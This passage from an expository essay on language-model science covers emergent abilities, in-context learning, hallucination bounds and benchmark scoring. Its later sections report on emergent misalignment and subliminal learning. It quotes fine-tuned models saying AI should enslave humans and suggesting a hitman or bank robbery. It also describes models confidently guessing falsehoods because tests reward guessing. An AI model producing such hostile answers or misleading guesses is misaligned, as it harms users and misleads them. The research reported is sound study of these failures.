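The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 would usually get none of 200 questions right, so a small test makes it look incapable. The same arithmetic fits the addition results. If each sum had four independent digits, per-digit accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95% would give the scores of 1%, 8% and 80%.

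Schaeffer's group tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

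This is a strong point for the continuity view, because much of the apparent discontinuity comes from a familiar fact about measurement. The jump still matters to someone who wants a sum done correctly, since they need the whole answer to be right, and a person who looked only at exact-match scores would still have been surprised. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the argument had ruled out emergence. Wei's group had already considered in 2022 whether scoring explained the jumps and found it an incomplete explanation, partly because some of them occurred on classification tasks, which do not require a long answer.

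### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, whatever their size or amount of training.

On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems in the two languages, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of counting right answers.

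Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% to one option at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading its probability evenly, without getting any better at picking the right answer. So a smooth curve for a continuous measure does not always show that the ability is growing smoothly.

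Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on the random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small transformers of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of seeds. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

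Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size will see a single clean jump from failure to success about 57% of the time, and chance will determine the size at which it occurs. The average over many runs at each size would rise steadily.

Zhao's team still found the two groups when it used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the scoring had not created them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, or two attention units per layer, where successful runs first appeared, well before the networks were large enough for most runs to succeed.

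Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao's group instead took a model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around the level of guessing or better. A model three times larger consistently reached that level at 10%. The copies near zero had failed to relearn the multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about a simple skill than about knowledge.

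A statistician would recognise the problem of drawing conclusions from one run. Statisticians usually address it by repeating the experiment, but developers of the largest models can rarely afford to.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompts rely on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples without any change to its weights. Given a few English words with their French translations, it will translate the next one. In ordinary regression, by contrast, new examples have no effect until someone refits the model.

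One explanation is that the model approximates Bayesian inference. Its training text contains many tasks, so predicting the next word requires inferring which task the current passage involves. Suppose that 99% of lists of film reviews label the favourable ones "positive", 1% swap the labels, and a tenth of the labels in either kind of list are mistakes. Each swapped label then multiplies the odds that the list is swapped by 9. If the first three labels are swapped, the probability rises from 1% to 88%. TabPFN, the network for tables, works on the same principle.

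Small transformers fit this explanation well. In 2022 Garg and colleagues trained some on lists of inputs and outputs from random linear functions. Given examples from a new function, the networks predicted about as well as least squares. Raventós and colleagues then varied the number of functions in the training data. With few functions, a network behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior included only those functions. With enough of them, it behaved like ridge regression, which corresponds to a prior over all linear functions, and it could generalise to functions that were not in its training data.

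The evidence from full language models is more mixed. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the labels in the prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the topic, the possible labels and the format. In 2023, other researchers found that large models could follow swapped labels that smaller ones mostly ignored. A Bayesian explanation can fit both results if the prior is assumed to be stronger or weaker, which makes it hard to refute.

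In 2024, Falck and colleagues tested a more specific consequence of Bayesian inference. If a Bayesian adds imaginary examples drawn from their own predictions, their later predictions should not drift on average, because they have learned nothing new. The language models they tested sometimes violated this rule. Regression describes in-context learning well in small networks trained for it, but Bayesian inference is at best an approximation for large language models.

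### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that both sides of the debate over sudden jumps use the word "emergence" loosely. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a new and simpler description of the system predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from quantities such as pressure without following every molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden. Nobody would use the word for a computer program that fails until someone writes its final loop and then works perfectly, even though the change is sudden.

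On this definition, test scores are not enough to show emergence, so researchers have to look inside the network. The network that learned modular addition is a good candidate, since researchers found a short description of how it works. For larger tasks, the evidence is less complete. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer trained on legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to have formed an internal representation of the board. A later study suggested that it had instead learned a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also reject double descent as evidence of emergence because linear and polynomial regression show it too.

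Their definition is useful for deciding whether a network has reorganised itself, but less useful for predicting whether its next version will gain a new ability. A developer needs to prepare for a dangerous ability whether or not it has a simple internal description.

### Forecasting loss and forecasting abilities

As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. Even an accurate scaling law for loss would not have predicted which abilities would appear or when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are.

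A model's abilities can be hard to forecast even if its loss falls predictably. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate skills, some of which are needed far more often than others to predict text. Suppose that it learns each skill all at once, the most useful first, and that the kth skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k^(1 + a). After n skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. The loss then follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each skill abruptly, and the power law can't be used to predict which skill the model will learn next.

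Forecasters therefore try to relate loss to performance on particular tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes mixed results, including one analysis in which only 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Loss is a much better guide to ability when the training text stays the same, even if the network's design changes. But developers often change the text, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup could alter the relationship so much that the fitted formula no longer applied.

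Looking inside the models may work better. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms that the random seed affects which abilities appear in Pythia language models. It links jumps in ability to the sudden learning of attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model uses. Larger models learn these patterns sooner on average. By altering a few attention units in a model that lacked an ability, the researchers could produce the ability before it would have arisen naturally.

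*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successful forecasts for individual training runs of small networks, based on an internal change that comes before the ability. In an artificial language where that change was useful for another reason, the change alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the researchers had made the ability impossible to learn. A stricter rule, which combined the change with other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. The researchers could not test forecasts for individual runs on public models, because all the Pythia runs gained the ability after the same amount of text. The stricter rule also requires knowing part of the mechanism in advance, which is difficult for an ability that no model has yet shown.

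## Language models that state falsehoods with confidence

A language model can predict text very well and still state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for filing research that cited cases a model had hallucinated.

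Kalai and his co-authors trace hallucinations to two ordinary causes. A model trained to imitate text has to fill in rare facts that it had no chance to learn, and developers then compare models on tests where a guess can raise a model's score and carries no penalty. The first part of the argument is based on a statistical estimate from 1953.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays ten times: Albert Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three local councillors once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention is of someone new is 30%, because three of the ten mentions are of people who appear exactly once.

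The estimate works because a mention picked at random from the ten can be treated as the last one. That mention introduces someone new only if the person appears nowhere else in the list, which is true of three of the ten mentions. Alan Turing devised the estimate and I. J. Good published it. It is very rough with ten mentions, but with a million independent mentions, by a theorem of McAllester and Ortiz, it is within 0.6 percentage points of the true chance with 99% probability, however common or rare the individual people are.

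In the 1980s, engineers building language models from counts of short word sequences used the same estimate to decide how much probability to reserve for sequences missing from the training text.

### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimate to derive a lower limit on how often certain models state falsehoods. The limit matters most for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in real text.

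Suppose a model is trained on the ten birthday mentions and only repeats them. It gives no probability to anyone else's birthday, although other people account for about 30% of the birthdays in real text, so it is miscalibrated. A calibrated model has to give about 30% of its probability to people who are not in its training data. It has no information about their birthdays, so it can only spread this probability over 365 dates for each person. Only one of those dates is right, so nearly all of the 30% goes to falsehoods.

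Kalai and Vempala's simplest general result is that, with probability at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that every statement missing from the text is equally likely to be true. The second assumption favours the model, since errors in the text would give it falsehoods to copy. The network's size and design do not appear in the bound at all.

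Kalai and Vempala's main example is trivial posts, such as one saying that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. If half of these posts appear only once, about half of a calibrated model's statements of this kind will be false. They also constructed a nearly calibrated model whose rate of falsehoods is no higher than the share of facts that appear once, so no general bound could be much stronger.

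### From generating statements to classifying them

The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its central idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from real text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

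model's error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/F − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of real text. The inequality holds for any model, provided the real text contains no falsehoods and the number of plausible statements is finite.

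The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. The first is a falsehood that the model produces with probability above the threshold of 1/F. The test includes any given falsehood with probability 1/(2F), so each mistake of this kind adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the error rate on the test.

The second case is a valid statement below the threshold. If such statements make up a share b of real text, they add b/2 to the test's error rate. The model gives a total probability of at least b − δ to everything below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most V/F of this, because there are V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/F. The rest, at least b − δ − V/F, must fall on falsehoods. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

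If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate implies that about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text leaves out. Without those dates, the model does no better than a coin toss on these people and gets half of them wrong, which is 10% of the test. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. The error rate is therefore at least about 2 × 10% − 2/364 − δ, or 19.5% − δ.

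The full theorem also accounts for random variation in the training sample. With 100 million training examples, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% − δ, and some calibrated model has an error rate of 20.1% or less. The earlier bound guarantees nothing here, because its third term is 300/364, or 82%.

Ordinary training tends to make δ small because, if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities would lower its loss. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, though less so after further training to make it a better assistant.

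The link to classification also covers errors with other causes. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar weakness. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes fragments of words instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

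This part of the argument supports the continuity view well. Capacity bounds could not explain why image networks succeed, but explaining false statements is easier because it only requires showing that some facts cannot be learned from the data. The theory also predicts which facts a model will get wrong, while statistics could not make a comparable prediction for the asthma rule. However, Kalai and Vempala published their bound after hallucinations had become notorious, so it explained them only in hindsight.

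### Facts that appear often

Language models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. The theory predicts this, because training text repeats the capitals many times. But training text also repeats the titles of most books and articles, and invented references are still among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their bound does not explain these. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every reference along with everything else it learns, but they do not derive this from their theory.

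The bound also leaves out facts that follow from rules. Perhaps nobody has ever written down that 17 is less than 124,398, but a model that has learned how numbers work can state it safely. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts such facts with the publication date of *The Shining*, which no rule determines and a model can learn only through repetition. Many facts lie in between. If someone ate a sandwich at a café last Tuesday, they have been to that café, so the two facts are not independent, although the bound assumes they are.

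Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text might produce, whether or not it is true. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that would never appear there counts as a hallucination.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the bound. They considered treating it as an equation and estimating its coefficients, but the coefficients varied a great deal with the model and the data, so they relied only on the general relationship between rare facts, miscalibration and hallucination. The bound is a better guide to which kinds of fact are risky than to how often a particular model will be wrong.

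### Whether a model can avoid hallucinating

Kalai and his co-authors argue that hallucination is not inevitable, though some readers have taken these results to mean that it is. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

Such a program is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because it answers "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text. It differs from the text without being overconfident, and an assistant does not need to imitate text. Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations by training a model further after it has learned to predict text, though this makes it less calibrated.

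Das and Srivastava asked whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. One of the original bounds becomes uninformative as the training data grow, which left open the possibility that enough data would prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not weaken this way, so more data cannot eliminate hallucination if the model keeps producing new statements.

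A model can still avoid stating a falsehood by saying "I don't know", which adds no new claim. The result also covers only arbitrary facts, because it assumes that a model cannot tell which new statements are true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many language models guess even when they could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

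*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model is right with probability c, its expected score for answering is c − L(1 − c), which is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when the model's confidence exceeds 75%.

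| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also propose that test designers state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They recommend changing the main tests instead of adding separate ones for hallucination, which developers can more easily ignore.

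*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models from 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Right, normal use | Wrong, normal use | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
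|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 7. Most users would probably welcome that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score, even when the question did not include the penalty. The penalty itself therefore creates much of the incentive. Stating the penalty in the question also helped in some cases, raising GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18.

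The models were still overconfident. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a model how confident it should be before answering. A model that admits uncertainty when a test states the penalty may still guess in an ordinary conversation.

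Proving that guessing raises accuracy is easy, but showing that this is why hallucinations persist is harder because it depends on how companies train and choose their models. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that tests encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a percentage of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

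A year later, the company's articles on new models gave very different rates for the leading ones.

| Model | When measured | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

These rates are percentages of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If two models each answered 60% of all questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% would give false answers to about 24% of all questions, and the one with a rate of 4% would give false answers to fewer than 2%.

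The low rates are consistent with the lower bound, which allows a model to avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. They confirm that declining to answer works in practice and doesn't require much knowledge. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. But the bound does little to explain why the rates differ so much. The leading companies all train on enormous amounts of text, and the share of facts that appear only once is unlikely to differ enough to produce a gap between 4% and 59%. Differences in later training are a more plausible cause.

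The evidence for the claim about incentives is mixed. The gap suggests that guessing depends heavily on developers' choices, as Kalai and colleagues argue. But Google achieved a rate of 4% while many tests still gave no credit for declining to answer, so those tests do not force a company to build a model that guesses.

Some scoring has also begun to change. In the main index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on the factual test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If the index simply adds these parts, a wrong guess lowers the score about as much as a right one raises it for a model that gets half of the questions right and rarely guesses on the rest. Such a model would gain from guessing only when it is more than roughly 50% confident. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributed Argon's high score on the previous version of the index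 partly to fewer hallucinations. But Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58 points to Argon's 50, despite guessing far more often.

These models differ in many ways besides how their developers score them, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the scoring. A better test would be to train the same model twice, choosing between versions by accuracy in one run and by a score that penalizes wrong answers in the other, and then compare how often the two finished models guess.

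## Language models that misbehave broadly after narrow training

Training a language model further can change behaviour that the new examples don't cover. In February 2025, researchers reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later that year, researchers reported that a model could pick up a liking for an animal by training on lists of numbers from another model. In both cases, what the model learned depended on its earlier training as well as on the new examples.

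### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the first experiment and several later ones in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In the first, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. On new requests of the same kind, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended.

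They then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They used GPT-4o to grade each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They selected the questions, so 20% is not the rate a user would see in ordinary conversation.

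Flawed code alone does not produce the effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code with requests that asked for the flaws, for example for teaching. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without the same broad hostility, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The researchers suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

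The rate of misbehavior ranged from about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 to almost zero in GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5. Other researchers have found some effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and in most model families the effect grows with size. It also appeared in a Qwen model that had never been trained as an assistant, so safety training is not the cause.

When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, every insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers, including models that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tested only ordinary questions could have judged those models safe.

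### A villain among the features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known explanation. The OpenAI researchers first showed that the effect is not limited to code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

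They then compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a mechanistic interpretability tool that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary training text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

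On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, its first long training on text. A villain is more likely than a helpful expert to provide flawed code without mentioning the flaws, so strengthening the villain features lowers the loss on the new examples of such code. Villains in the pretraining text also do many other bad things, so the model becomes more likely to imitate those too.

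Later work supports part of this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. The search returned stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour.

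### Whether there is a single direction

If the same villain character caused every case of broad misbehavior, models fine-tuned on different bad data should change internally in the same way. An earlier study found that they mostly did. The directions of the models' changes usually had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the direction associated with misalignment depends on the training data. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

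Li's group argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that resemble the training data. The researchers used each model's internal representations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test questions lay from the average training question. The further away a question was, the less harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They found no consistent pattern of this kind when they instead told the original models to act evil, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character.

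This is the best evidence that a statistical measure can forecast where the harm will spread, though not whether any harm will occur. The distance depends on the training questions, not the answers, so it would be the same for the correct and incorrect advice in the OpenAI experiments, even though only the incorrect advice caused harm. The correlation also appears to use averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which would make it look stronger than it is for single questions.

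Small details of the data also matter. When Li's group rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. Wang's group had restored good behaviour with 35 short training steps on secure code, and in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) a few good examples also seemed to restore it at once. But much of the second result came from a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

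### Why training finds the broad solution

*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the difficulty of training a model to give bad medical advice while keeping it harmless otherwise. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. When the researchers added a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour on other subjects, the resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

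They then found that the broad solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one, with smaller changes to the weights, and that random disturbances harmed it less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the broad one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for better-behaved solutions by varying the learning rate during training on risky financial advice, but found none that was clearly better aligned at a similar loss.

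A regression with two coefficients shows why training on one subject can spill over to others. Suppose that

harm = b₀ + b₁c

where c measures how strongly the model registers that a question is medical, and is zero for all other questions. Both coefficients start at zero, and we train only on medical questions, with a target of 1. If c is 1, any coefficients that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent reaches (0.5, 0.5), the smallest pair that fits, so predicted harm on every other subject rises to 0.5. If c is 0.1, it rises to 0.99, and if c is 3, to only 0.1. The spillover depends on how the model represented the questions before this training began.

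One difference is that the network moved away from its narrow solution, whereas a regression that starts from its narrow solution stays there because that solution already fits perfectly. The network's narrow solution therefore cannot have fitted as well as the regression's.

Replying to a comment, one of the researchers suggested why a narrow model might have a higher loss than a broad one. A narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and even rare failures to do so can add a lot to its loss. Suppose a broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8. A narrow model gives it 0.9 on 95% of questions, but only 0.01 on the 5% it fails to recognise as medical. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.86, yet its average loss is 0.33 against the broad model's 0.22. The commenter objected that language models recognise medical questions easily, and nobody has yet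 measured whether such failures explain the difference in loss.

### The odds between two explanations

A statistician would say that 6,000 examples of insecure code do not reveal whether their source is bad only at code or bad in general, much as patient records could not separate equally good models that disagree. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if bad in general ÷ probability of the data if bad at code only)

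If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not move, however many examples there are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before fine-tuning the hypothesis "good everywhere" has a probability of 98%, "bad in general" 1.6% and "bad at code only" 0.4%, and that each flawed answer is nine times as probable under either bad hypothesis as under the good one.

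| Flawed answers seen | Good everywhere | Bad in general | Bad at code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 80% | 20% |
| 6,000 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The data rule out the good hypothesis almost at once but leave the odds between the other two at 4 to 1. Those odds come from pretraining, and they favor the broad hypothesis if text on the internet contains many more people who are wicked in general than people who are wicked only when they program.

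The same calculation explains the control result, where a teacher asks for the flawed code. A good assistant would also write that code, so the examples are about equally probable under all three hypotheses, and the probability of "good everywhere" stays at 98%.

This is an analogy, because gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule. The assumption of equal fit is also only roughly true, since the broad solution had the lower loss. Even a small advantage adds up, because if the broad hypothesis made each example 0.1% more probable, 6,000 examples would multiply its odds by about 400. But the bias from pretraining still matters, because the broad solution fits better only in a network that already represents general badness more readily than badness about one subject. Calling the broad solution simpler does not explain why pretraining produces such a representation, which is still an open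 question.

### What experts expected

Before the experiment, a statistician could have warned that the training examples did not determine how the model would behave outside programming, and that a test set of programming requests would not reveal it. To predict hostility, they would also have needed GPT-4o's starting odds, which no one had measured. If the model had stayed harmless outside programming, the same formula with different starting odds would have explained that result equally well.

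The little direct evidence about expert predictions points the same way. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers write that, as far as they know, no one had predicted this type of behaviour. Li's group reports discovering it by accident. One commenter on the forum post did not find the results shocking, but still would have predicted somewhat less generalisation.

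Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite work from 2023 that partly anticipated this effect, in which fine-tuning on harmless examples somewhat weakened a model's safety training. They found something similar when they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused the most misalignment, but the most popular answers caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model forgetting its safety training rather than adopting a villainous persona.

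Researchers have since been able to forecast this misbehavior to some extent. The same group could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful a model's answers to different questions would become from its internal activity before fine-tuning. Wang's group found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

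### A preference passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a person who reads the training data can at least see that the code is bad. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where a reader would see nothing wrong with the data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

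The effect can be large, but it can be much smaller when the test leaves out the instructions used in fine-tuning. In the experiment with wolves, a Qwen model mentioned them in 9% of its answers before any fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned and tested students with the model's standard opening instructions, the best student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. With instructions that called the model ChatGPT at both stages, the best reached 98%. When the researchers used the standard instructions for fine-tuning but left them out of the test, no student exceeded 13%. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that other researchers have also passed on traits through computer code and written reasoning.

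### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, and its central idea applies to a regression with two coefficients. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0). The teacher's output for the input (2, 1) represents the trait. The teacher takes one training step that raises this output, moving its coefficients to (0.2, 0.1). The student never sees that input. It takes one step towards the teacher's output for a different input, with a learning rate of 0.5.

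| Student's training input | Teacher's output | Student's new coefficients | Student's output for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.05 |
| (1, −3) | −0.1 | (−0.05, 0.15) | 0.05 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

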